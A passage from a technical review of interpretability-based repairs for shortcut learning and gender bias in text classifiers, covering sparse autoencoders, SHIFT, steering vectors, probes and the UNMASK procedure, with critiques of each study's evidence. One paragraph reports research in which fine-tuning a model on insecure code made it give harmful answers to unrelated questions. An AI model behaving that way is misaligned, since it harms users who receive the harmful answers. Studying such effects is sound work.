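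$$p=\text{softmax}\bigl((W\odot Q)\,f+b\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the list of 30 feature values, *W* holds the final layer's weights, *b* is a constant for each label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Q* is a table the same size as *W* that starts with a 1 in every position. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two tables position by position, so setting a column of *Q* to zeros disconnects one feature from every label. The researchers then retrained *W* and *b* on the original data while keeping the features fixed. All results are averages over three networks.

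They first tested whether crowd workers could tell good features from bad ones. They ranked the features by the workers' ratings and disabled ten at a time. For a network trained on 500 restaurant reviews, the F1 score was 73.2 with all 30 features. It fell to 67.6 without the ten best-rated features and rose to 74.3 without the ten worst-rated. For a network that sorted product reviews into four categories, the score fell from 82.9 to 74.4 without the ten best-rated features and to 82.1 without the ten worst-rated. The ratings therefore reflected how useful the features were, but even the worst-rated features could be useful. The method did not work on LSTMs, where disabling the middle ten features on restaurant reviews did more damage than disabling the top ten.

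The second experiment tried to reduce gender bias in two tasks, telling surgeons from nurses by their biographies and detecting abusive tweets. Each bias measure takes the error rates on texts that mention men and on texts that mention women, and adds up their differences from the overall error rate. When the crowd's votes gave disappointing results, the researchers asked a single annotator to disable every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word.

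| Task and repair | Features disabled | F1 score | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, no repair | 0 | 95.0 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Biographies, crowd votes | 11.3 | 93.4 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| Biographies, one annotator | 12 | 93.3 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Tweets, no repair | 0 | 78.3 | 23.2 | 21.2 |
| Tweets, crowd votes | 12 | 77.0 | 30.3 | 22.0 |
| Tweets, one annotator | 18 | 74.3 | 20.5 | 18.4 |

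The crowd's repair increased the bias on tweets, and also when the researchers tested the same networks on Wikipedia comments. Many features responded to phrases that combined a gendered word with real evidence, such as "his surgical expertise", and most workers judged these features relevant. The annotator's stricter rule removed them, but on tweets it lowered F1 by four points and produced a fairly small reduction in bias.

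The third experiment tested the networks on texts from new sources. In the task of separating posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, the researchers used the workers' votes to disable about 14 features, many of which responded to names such as "Keith". The F1 score fell from 85.3 to 82.8 on newsgroup posts but rose from 73.1 to 79.9 on the web pages about religion that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. For sentiment, the researchers trained the networks on clothing reviews and disabled six features after the vote. One responded to "my … year old", which was common in favourable reviews by parents. The score fell from 86.2 to 85.6 on clothing and rose from 69.5 to 70.1 on music. The researchers did not try disabling six features at random, so the small gain on music is weak evidence that the workers chose well.

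Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that the method would be laborious for larger models. The final layer of a standard BERT has 768 features, so collecting ten judgements per feature would take 7,680 judgements. A single feature can also respond to both useful and harmful patterns, and switching it off is then a poor repair because the model loses the useful ones too.

### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

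Sparse autoencoders address the problem of mixed features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations *x* from the language model as a sum of many simpler parts, only a few of which are active at once:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x)$$

Each *v* is a fixed direction, which ideally corresponds to one recognisable pattern, and *f* is how strongly that pattern is present. The constant *b* is the same for every text, and ε is what the autoencoder does not reproduce. The autoencoder learns the patterns without labels. Training minimises the size of ε plus a penalty on the total of the *f* values, which pushes most of them to zero.

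Suppose an activation consists of the two numbers (2.0, 0.9). The autoencoder approximates it as 1.4 × (1, 0) for "female" plus 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) for "academic", which gives (2.0, 0.8) and leaves an error of (0, 0.1). To remove "female", the developer sets its strength to zero and keeps everything else, including the error. The language model then continues its calculation with (0.6, 0.9).

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the activation, but they still failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. If a shortcut lies in that remainder, researchers cannot see it or switch it off through the features.

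### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features in a repair method called SHIFT. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's answers, using a version of integrated gradients, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect each one, by reading texts that activate it strongly and checking which words it makes the language model more likely to produce.
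3. Set the features that the person judges irrelevant to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still off.

They tested it on short professional biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. Reweighting the data could not have helped, because it contained no female professors or male nurses to give more weight to. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

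SHIFT's first step found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The table's gender column shows the share of the classifier's answers that would be right if the task were to guess the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

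| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 ordinary network units chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is one of the clearest successes in using explanations to repair a model. With retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training data included no female professors or male nurses. The researchers also tried to inspect ordinary units of the network instead of autoencoder features, but gave up because hardly any were interpretable.

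Marks and colleagues say that the method works even if nobody knows the shortcut in advance. Their experiment doesn't establish this, since the people who inspected the features had built the gender shortcut into the data themselves. In experiments with images, Adebayo and colleagues found that people who have not been warned about a shortcut often fail to notice it. Marks and colleagues also tested the method on only one classifier, built on one very small language model.

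Two later papers tried to improve on SHIFT using the same biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% without retraining, compared with 76.0% for general autoencoders. However, it used gender labels to choose the features and tried different numbers of them, while 76.0% is the same figure that Marks and colleagues got from human judgement. Some of the gain may therefore come from the labels. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the relevant features by fitting a sparse linear classifier. It reports needing much less computing time than SHIFT and fewer features, which would leave less for a person to read.

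The same technique can trace how a model handles grammar. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should be "does", to agree with "athlete", but the nearest noun, "managers", is plural. Marks and colleagues found features in Pythia-70M that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others that detect the boundaries of the clause in between, and others that promote singular or plural verbs. The 86 components they examined accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance on such sentences. The researchers did not use this analysis to correct agreement errors.

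### A benchmark that ranks a perfect autoencoder too low

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. A language model can take the place of the human judge. Alternatively, a program trains a classifier to predict the unwanted attribute, such as gender, and removes the features that this classifier relies on most. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the removal recovers:

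$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

The three accuracies are for the repaired classifier, the unrepaired classifier, and a classifier trained directly on the intended label. For SHIFT without retraining, the figures above give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, includes this measure as "spurious correlation removal".

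In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained autoencoders so that the direction used to detect a feature matches the direction used to write it back. On Pythia-160M, these autoencoders scored higher on the benchmark than standard ones, regardless of how many features were active at once. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, they scored slightly lower with about 110 or fewer active features and higher with more.

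It is doubtful whether such differences mean anything. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the benchmark five times on one autoencoder, changing only the random seed. Two single scores had to differ by at least 0.03 to be reliably different when the benchmark removed ten features, and by at least 0.09 when it removed 500. With ten features removed, which is the usual setting, the scores of two out of four autoencoders fell as they were trained further. Chanin also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, where a perfect autoencoder that reproduced those features exactly ranked below 11 of the 35 that had to learn them. When the benchmark removed 500 features, better autoencoders generally scored worse.

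A possible reason is that the benchmark removes a fixed number of features. If a perfect autoencoder represents gender with a single feature, removing ten also removes nine that the classifier may need. SHIFT does not have this problem, because a person decides how many features to remove. Chanin recommends avoiding the benchmark, and a developer choosing an autoencoder for a repair would do better to test the repair itself. Chanin also cites several studies in which simpler methods outperformed autoencoders, such as one where logistic regression was better at detecting concepts.

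### Features that match by chance

Searching thousands of features for ones related to a task will turn up some by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Enkhbayar generated an artificial copy of each feature that had the same correlations with the other features but contained no information about sentiment, then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from both the originals and the copies.

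If a feature is irrelevant, its copy should get the larger weight about half the time. The number of copies that far outweighed their originals is therefore an estimate of how many originals far outweighed their copies by chance. With the share of false discoveries limited to 10%, 129 of the 512 features passed.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or accidental correlations is too strong, because a feature can also fail when a similar feature already supplies the same information. The guarantee also relies on the assumption that feature values follow a bell curve, but autoencoder features are zero most of the time.

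A feature for "Spielberg" would pass the test if his films really had better reviews in the dataset, so a developer looking for shortcuts cannot assume that a feature that passes is valid evidence. Passing also does not show that the model uses the feature, as Enkhbayar acknowledges.

Features can also be unstable or incomplete. Chanin cites a study in which only about 30% of features reappeared when researchers retrained an autoencoder with a different random seed, so two people repairing the same model could have quite different features to choose from. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, describe a problem called feature absorption. For example, a feature for Asia may stay inactive when a text mentions India because a separate feature for India already covers it. Similarly, a feature for women might be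 inactive for "actress", so switching it off would leave part of the shortcut in place.

### Keeping the feature and blocking the shortcut

Switching a feature off is the wrong repair for a cue such as "not", which the model needs. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that might suit such cases better. It preserves what the model already knows about a cue and prevents further training from making the model rely on it more.

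The developer first trains a copy of the model in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single pattern in how each set of weights changed. In mathematical terms, this is the pair of directions *u* and *v* that accounts for the largest part of the change. The developer then discards the copy and trains the original model again, removing that pattern from every update *g*:

$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}$$

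The angle brackets measure how much of the pattern the update contains. In one test, training a model to write insecure code had also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method removed all the harmful answers and kept 98% of the gain on the coding task. In another test, the method more than halved a political drift that came from training on financial advice.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test linguistic errors, and their method assumes that the shortcut changes the weights more strongly and uniformly than the task does. This assumption is plausible when every training example has the same slant. But the "not" shortcut affects only the minority of inference pairs that contain a negation, so the strongest pattern in the weight changes could easily be something the model needs.

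### Translating "she"

An explanation can also suggest a repair that leaves the model's internals unchanged. Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, studied translation from English into Spanish and German, where the word for a profession usually shows the person's gender. If an English sentence refers to a mechanic as "she", the Spanish should be "la mecánica". They tested the largest versions of Flan-T5 and mT0, two models trained to follow instructions, and used integrated gradients to measure how much the English pronoun contributed to the choice of the translated profession word. These are the results for Spanish:

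| Person in the sentence | Flan-T5 accuracy | Flan-T5 pronoun score | mT0 accuracy | mT0 pronoun score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a stereotypically male job | 39.5% | 0.174 | 11.5% | 0.201 |
| Man in a stereotypically female job | 80.0% | 0.150 | 86.0% | 0.177 |
| Woman in a stereotypically female job | 76.4% | 0.161 | 36.6% | 0.203 |
| Man in a stereotypically male job | 95.0% | 0.162 | 94.3% | 0.189 |

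Both models tended to use masculine forms, and mT0 did so even for most women in stereotypically female jobs. Attanasio and colleagues report that the models systematically gave the pronoun little weight when they got the gender wrong. The researchers therefore picked four sentences in which the model had given the pronoun little weight, had people translate them, and used them as examples in the prompt. The resulting translations were significantly fairer.

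The diagnosis is less certain than the repair. In the table, the pronoun scores are mostly higher for women, whose translations were much less accurate. One explanation is that a model with a masculine default can translate "he" correctly without using the pronoun. The scores also don't show which gender the pronoun favoured, and they cover only translations in which a program could find the expected profession word, which for Flan-T5 was 64% in Spanish and 39% in German. The repair doesn't confirm the diagnosis either, because four good examples with "she" might help a model whatever the cause of its errors.

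### Counting corrections and new errors

A repair can raise a model's accuracy even if it also makes many correct answers wrong. For example, the repair by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts by about 17 percentage points. It could have corrected the answers to 17% of the prompts and broken none, or corrected 30% and broken 13%. Developers should therefore report both percentages and compare them with those for a random change of the same size.

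In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this for medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. They gave two language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous. Steerling-8B caught 51 of the hazards and Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65, or 45%. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on Qwen's activations, distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC (another name for AUC) of 98.2%. The researchers then tried to use this information to improve the answers.

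Steerling-8B passes its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts, which a developer can raise or lower. For Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards. They also computed a steering vector, the difference between Qwen's average activations for the hazards it caught and those it missed, and added it while the model answered. The results for Steerling-8B cover only the 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor.

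| Change | Misses corrected | Correct answers broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
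| Qwen, steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Concept steering corrected a fifth of the misses, but it broke more answers than it corrected, as the second column shows, and did no better than random changes. It worked by setting hazard concepts to zero, which should make a model less likely to notice hazards, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model.

The strong steering vector's result is harder to attribute to chance. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, 23 changed answers would split 19 to 4 or more unevenly only about once in 400 times. Activation patching, another method in the study, added nearly the same vector one layer earlier and produced a net gain of 11 correct answers at its highest strength.

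These gains are probably overstated. The researchers computed the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and strength 10 was the best of five settings. They ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at that strength. But at strength 5, a random vector had a net effect of −6, compared with +10 for the steering vector. The comparison also leaves out the 256 harmless cases, so a vector that made Qwen call every message urgent would correct all 79 misses and break none of the 65 correct answers.

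The autoencoder result is weak evidence against autoencoders. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token, which is not very sparse. Changing 20 features may have been too small a disturbance to matter. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but did not test this. The study covers one task and two fairly small models, so it cannot show that such repairs fail in general.

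### Information that a model holds but does not use

The probe's 98.2% and Qwen's 45% measure different things, so Basu and colleagues should not have subtracted them to get a 53-percentage-point gap between the information inside the model and its answers. The probe's accuracy was 96% and Qwen's was 70%. Part of the remaining difference comes from the program that read Qwen's answers, which looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the measured share of hazards Qwen caught rose from 45% to 73%.

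The probe may also have relied partly on where each text came from. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the cases written by a doctor, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of a text would be right 80% of the time. This probe cannot have relied on the source alone, because it made only about 15 errors in total. Even if all of them were in the doctor's 200 cases, it would still have classified 92% of those correctly.

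Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the model's answer depends only on *a*. If *b* is high for hazards and low for other cases, a probe can learn to read *b* and classify every case correctly. Raising *b* will then change the probe's output but not the model's answer.

A network's activations can hold information that a particular answer does not depend on, because they have to preserve much of the text's wording. A probe may therefore detect hazards just from words such as "overdose". The triage results fit this explanation, because a probe on Qwen's first layer reached an AUROC of 96.4%, before the model had done most of its processing.

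The choice of features may also help explain why SHIFT succeeded where the triage autoencoder failed. Marks and colleagues chose features by their estimated effect on the classifier's answers, while Basu and colleagues chose features that were more active for hazards, whether or not those features affected the answer. SHIFT also had an easier task, since it only had to remove a signal from a simple classifier, while the triage repair had to change what a model wrote.

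A developer can still use information that the model ignores. Basu and colleagues suggest running the probe alongside the model and sending a case to a person when the two disagree. The probe doesn't have to explain the model's errors, but it does have to work on new data, so the developer should first test it on hazardous and harmless messages from the same source.

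## One procedure tested on inference, toxicity and sentiment datasets

Most of the repairs so far test one or two of the steps between finding a shared cue and improving the model. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates nearly all of these steps. It uses a language model, rather than attribution scores or internal features, to guess cues from the training texts, then uses edited texts to test which of them the classifier relies on.

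### From a guess to a tested cue

The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It describes each pattern in words and as a line of Python code that returns "true" or "false" for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description.
2. A program runs the code on all the examples and keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label, both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. It then selects ten, using their odds ratios, how often they occur and how well they predict the label.
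3. The program takes texts where a cue points to the wrong label, such as negated pairs that are not contradictions. It checks whether the classifier chooses that label more often than it does when the cue is absent.
4. GPT-4o makes counterfactual edits. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text, without seeing the original label, to check that the correct label is still the same. A cue passes if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, and by more than three percentage points on average.
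5. The code sorts the training data into groups by cue and label, and the developer uses the groups to retrain the classifier.

For MNLI, GPT-4o generated 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the program removed faulty code and near-duplicates. The language models cost less than $10 for a full run. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that the label was still correct for 94 of them.

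GPT-4o is instructed to propose only patterns that are irrelevant to the task. No person judges whether a proposed pattern is in fact valid evidence for the task, and the later steps do not check whether GPT-4o followed the instruction.

### Two ways to retrain

Last-layer reweighting keeps the features a network has learned and changes only how it combines them into an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a classifier normally, discard its last layer, and train a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. Suppose a network represents a harmless comment about Muslims as 0.2 for hostility and 1.0 for mentioning a religion, and labels a comment toxic if the weighted sum of these features exceeds 1. With weights of 2.0 and 0.9, the comment scores 1.3 and is wrongly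 labeled toxic. A new last layer with weights of 2.5 and 0.1 lowers the score to 0.6.

This works only if the network has learned the right features. In one of their experiments, a classifier learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using only pictures of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. On test pictures that included mismatched backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. With the backgrounds removed, it was 94%, so the network had learned what the birds looked like but relied too much on the background. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer, and they retrain on features from all layers instead.

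Product-of-experts training changes the whole network. The developer first trains a small model that receives only the cues, then trains the main model so that the product of the two predictions fits the labels:

$$p(y)\propto p_{\text{main}}(y)\;p_{\text{cue}}(y)$$

Suppose the cue model gives a negated pair a probability of 0.8 for contradiction and 0.1 for each other label. If the pair is a contradiction, the product is 0.8 even when the main model has no preference, so the main model has little to learn from it. If the pair is an entailment, the main model has to give entailment a probability of about 0.82 to bring the product up to 0.5. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that the cue model gets wrong. The developer discards the cue model after training.

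### Inference: nine cues in BERT, six in RoBERTa

The ten cues for MNLI amount to three shortcuts: word overlap, negative or absolute words, and hypothesis length. Nine cues passed the edit test for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten cues, with the average drop, in percentage points, in the probability BERT assigns to the associated label.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Fall | Edited pairs | Passed |
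|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Over half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | 78 | BERT |
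| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row as evidence that a strong pattern in a dataset need not affect a model. This evidence is weak for BERT. The average fall was larger than for two cues that passed, and by their own calculation, a test with 27 pairs would detect an effect of that size only 34% of the time. The difference between the models in the fifth row is more convincing, since removing that cue had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

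The edits also change more than one property. One hypothesis claims that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot" take that form because the style "is unknown", and deleted "all" twice from the premise. The edit removed four cues at once and counted as a test of each, so the measured fall is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. Some of the fall may also come from the rewording itself, because the test has no irrelevant edits for comparison. But the test can also understate how much a model relies on negation in general, because "cannot" is still a negation and is missing from the code's word list.

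The best repair for BERT was a version of product-of-experts training that gives extra weight to rare combinations of cue and label. It raised accuracy by 12.58 points to 64.99% on HANS, the test set for word-overlap shortcuts. The lower three rows of the table cover only pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

| HANS pairs | BERT | BERT, repaired | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, repaired |
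|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.4% | 65.0% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| Hypothesis reuses the premise's words | 9.5% | 55.5% | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken string from the premise | 1.4% | 19.3% | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| Hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise | 5.3% | 34.7% | 40.7% | 55.2% |

Unrepaired BERT scored close to the 50% expected by chance. The repair mainly helped with the first kind of pair, and BERT still got most pairs of the other two kinds wrong. Switching to unrepaired RoBERTa gained 22 points, far more than repairing BERT did, and required no diagnosis.

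The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) used product-of-experts training against known shortcuts and improved BERT from 62.4% to 67.9%, a smaller gain but a better final result. The simpler method of giving less weight to examples that the shortcut predicts well reached 69.2%. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), product-of-experts training gained 4.4 points with a cue model whose inputs included hand-written measures of word overlap.

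The improvement did not extend to ordinary inference data. BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 80.2% with standard product-of-experts training and 80.1% without a repair. On ANLI, a collection of pairs that people wrote to fool models, accuracy was between 23% and 30%, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

A developer who knows that a model relies on word overlap can also repair it more simply, by adding training examples. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the MNLI training data, most of their models did very well on HANS. BERT also improved on a separate set of overlap sentences with different vocabulary and grammar, greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones.

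### Toxicity: matching the hand-labelled groups

For CivilComments, six of UNMASK's ten cues contained words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations. They covered all eight of the dataset's identities except "male" and "female", although the procedure had not used the identity labels. The other four cues were terms for social issues such as sexism, frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". All ten passed the edit test for both models when GPT-4o could remove several cues together.

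Removing insults had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability for "toxic" by 67 points on average. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so the procedure confirmed that the classifier relies on insults without showing that this is an error. A person reading the list of cues would probably have removed insults from it before retraining.

Last-layer reweighting was the best repair here. It raised worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% for BERT and from 55.66% to 72.12% for RoBERTa, but lowered BERT's average accuracy by 1.6 points. The groups are the toxic and harmless comments about each of the eight identities. Kirichenko and colleagues had used hand-labelled groups to raise worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%. The difference between 71.84% and 70.1% is within the variation between training runs, so the automatic cues did about as well as the hand labels.

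However, most of the gain may not come from the identity labels. Only a minority of the comments are toxic, and *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that defined the 16 groups, reports that training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2% without any information about identities. That gain of 13.2 points is about the same as UNMASK's 12.9, though it was measured on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) likewise found that balancing only the toxicity labels worked nearly as well as balancing the groups on CivilComments.

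UNMASK's groups contain equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments too, and Ravuru and Srivastava do not report a repair that balances only the labels. Some evidence suggests that the cues also help. With the same reweighting, groups based on single words that had passed the same statistical filter reached 68.2%, 3.7 points less than UNMASK's. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also reports consistent gains from group-balanced last-layer retraining over ordinary training on balanced labels. A reasonable guess is that the cues account for a few points and the balanced labels for the rest. UNMASK cannot discover class imbalance, or many differences in topic, style and meaning, because no line of code about a single text can express them.

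Higher worst-group accuracy is also weak evidence that the identity shortcut is gone. A classifier that treats "Muslim" as a sign of abuse would wrongly flag harmless comments, but unrepaired BERT's worst group was *toxic* comments that mention Christians, which it failed to flag. BERT could improve on this group just by labeling more comments toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that RoBERTa started with lower worst-group accuracy because a model with stronger pretraining absorbs more demographic shortcuts, but RoBERTa may instead miss more toxic comments. A developer would have to compare the two models' accuracy on harmless comments to distinguish these explanations.

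### The best repair changes with the task

The table gives worst-group accuracy for both tasks. For inference, the worst group is usually neutral pairs that contain a negation, which are among the pairs the "not" model gets wrong. The test data has only 87 such pairs, so each one accounts for more than a percentage point of the group's accuracy.

| Repair | BERT, inference | BERT, toxicity | RoBERTa, inference | RoBERTa, toxicity |
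|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 59.0% | 71.3% | 55.7% |
| Last-layer reweighting | 37.9% | 71.8% | 70.9% | 72.1% |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 68.6% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 71.3% | 66.0% | 77.0% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts with extra weights | 73.2% | 64.7% | 77.0% | 61.8% |

Last-layer reweighting was the best method for toxicity but by far the worst of these for BERT on inference. It made BERT less accurate even though it reduced the model's reliance on the cues. The average effect of removing them shrank by 62%, compared with 52% for product-of-experts training.

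Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the inference result to shortcuts that are grammatical patterns spread over three labels, which a new last layer cannot separate. This cannot be the whole explanation, at least for negation, because Kirichenko and colleagues applied last-layer reweighting to BERT on the same dataset and raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%. They trained the new layer on held-out data and found that reusing training data worked less well. UNMASK reuses training data and also balances nine overlapping cues at once. Either difference could have hurt its performance on inference, although neither prevented it from working on toxicity.

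The choice of cues also interacts with the training method. When Ravuru and Srivastava used product-of-experts training on toxicity, worst-group accuracy was 69.3% with the ten words most strongly associated with a label, all insults, as cues and 66.0% with UNMASK's cues. Averaged over all 16 groups, the two classifiers differed by less than half a point. The classifier trained with the insult list did better on the worst group because it missed fewer toxic comments. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), adding the ordinary training loss to product-of-experts training improved results on misleading reading-comprehension questions but not on HANS.

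Such reversals are common. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 repair methods and found that the best method on the bird pictures was the second worst on another image dataset. They argue that two datasets should rank methods similarly if a shortcut makes both tasks harder to a similar degree. CivilComments met this standard reasonably well, but MNLI did not. The MNLI result is doubtful, though, because CivilComments was the only other language dataset and, as they note, their measure of difficulty is not comparable between image and language models.

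Their advice is to choose the method that works best on the most similar benchmark. This gave the best result on five of eight image datasets, but they could not test it on text. In their results, Group DRO came first on both MNLI and CivilComments. During training, it gives more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst. It needs group labels, which UNMASK's cues could supply, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not test it.

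### Sentiment: no cue passed

Ravuru and Srivastava used sentiment datasets to check the edit test. The statistical filter selected ten cues for SST-2, a two-label version of SST, and ten for IMDb, which contains long film reviews. Each cue was a list of evaluative words or phrases, such as "superb" and "excellent" or "stupid" and "crap". Five of the SST-2 cues and eight of the IMDb cues occurred often enough for testing, and none passed the edit test. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDb.

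They expected this result because sentiment classifiers are supposed to use evaluative words. But the edit test does not distinguish valid evidence from shortcuts. "Idiot" is evidence of toxicity much as "terrible" is evidence of a bad review, yet removing insults had a very large effect. The test measures whether a classifier can still label a text correctly when particular words are removed and the rest of the text supports the same label. BERT apparently could do this for reviews, but that doesn't mean it ignores the words.

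The edits may also have been unable to show that BERT relied on a cue, even if it did. An edited review must remain favourable or unfavourable, so GPT-4o has to leave or add other evaluative language. An average IMDb review has 231 tokens, enough to repeat the verdict several times. If BERT was nearly certain of most answers, its probabilities would barely change even when its underlying scores did. All eight IMDb cues had passed the earlier screening step, meaning that BERT chose the label associated with the cue unusually often when that label was wrong. This could be because BERT relied on the cues or because reviews that mix praise and criticism are harder to classify.

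*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) gives some support to the result. In that study, people made small edits that reversed the sentiment of IMDb reviews. An LSTM's accuracy fell from 79.3% on the original reviews to 55.7% on the edited ones, and BERT's fell less. On inference pairs with edited premises, BERT's accuracy fell by more than 30 points. BERT therefore seems to have learned sentiment more soundly than inference.

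BERT has still learned shortcuts from IMDb. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 100 reviews that contain a rating such as "8/10". Removing the rating changed 9% of BERT's predictions, and replacing it with an extreme rating of the opposite kind changed 38%. A line of code can detect such ratings, but they were not among UNMASK's ten cues, so the failure of those cues does not show that BERT uses no shortcuts on IMDb.

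Retraining on the eight IMDb cues did not help either. After last-layer reweighting, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.9% on IMDb and from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets, though it rose from 87.8% to 89.0% on SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava read this as support for testing cues before retraining. But the same method also failed for BERT on inference, where nine cues had passed, so an unsuccessful repair is poor evidence that the model did not use the cues. On toxicity, leaving out the one cue that failed a stricter edit test improved BERT's worst-group accuracy by only 1.2 points, less than the variation between runs. The sentiment experiments used one model and one training run.

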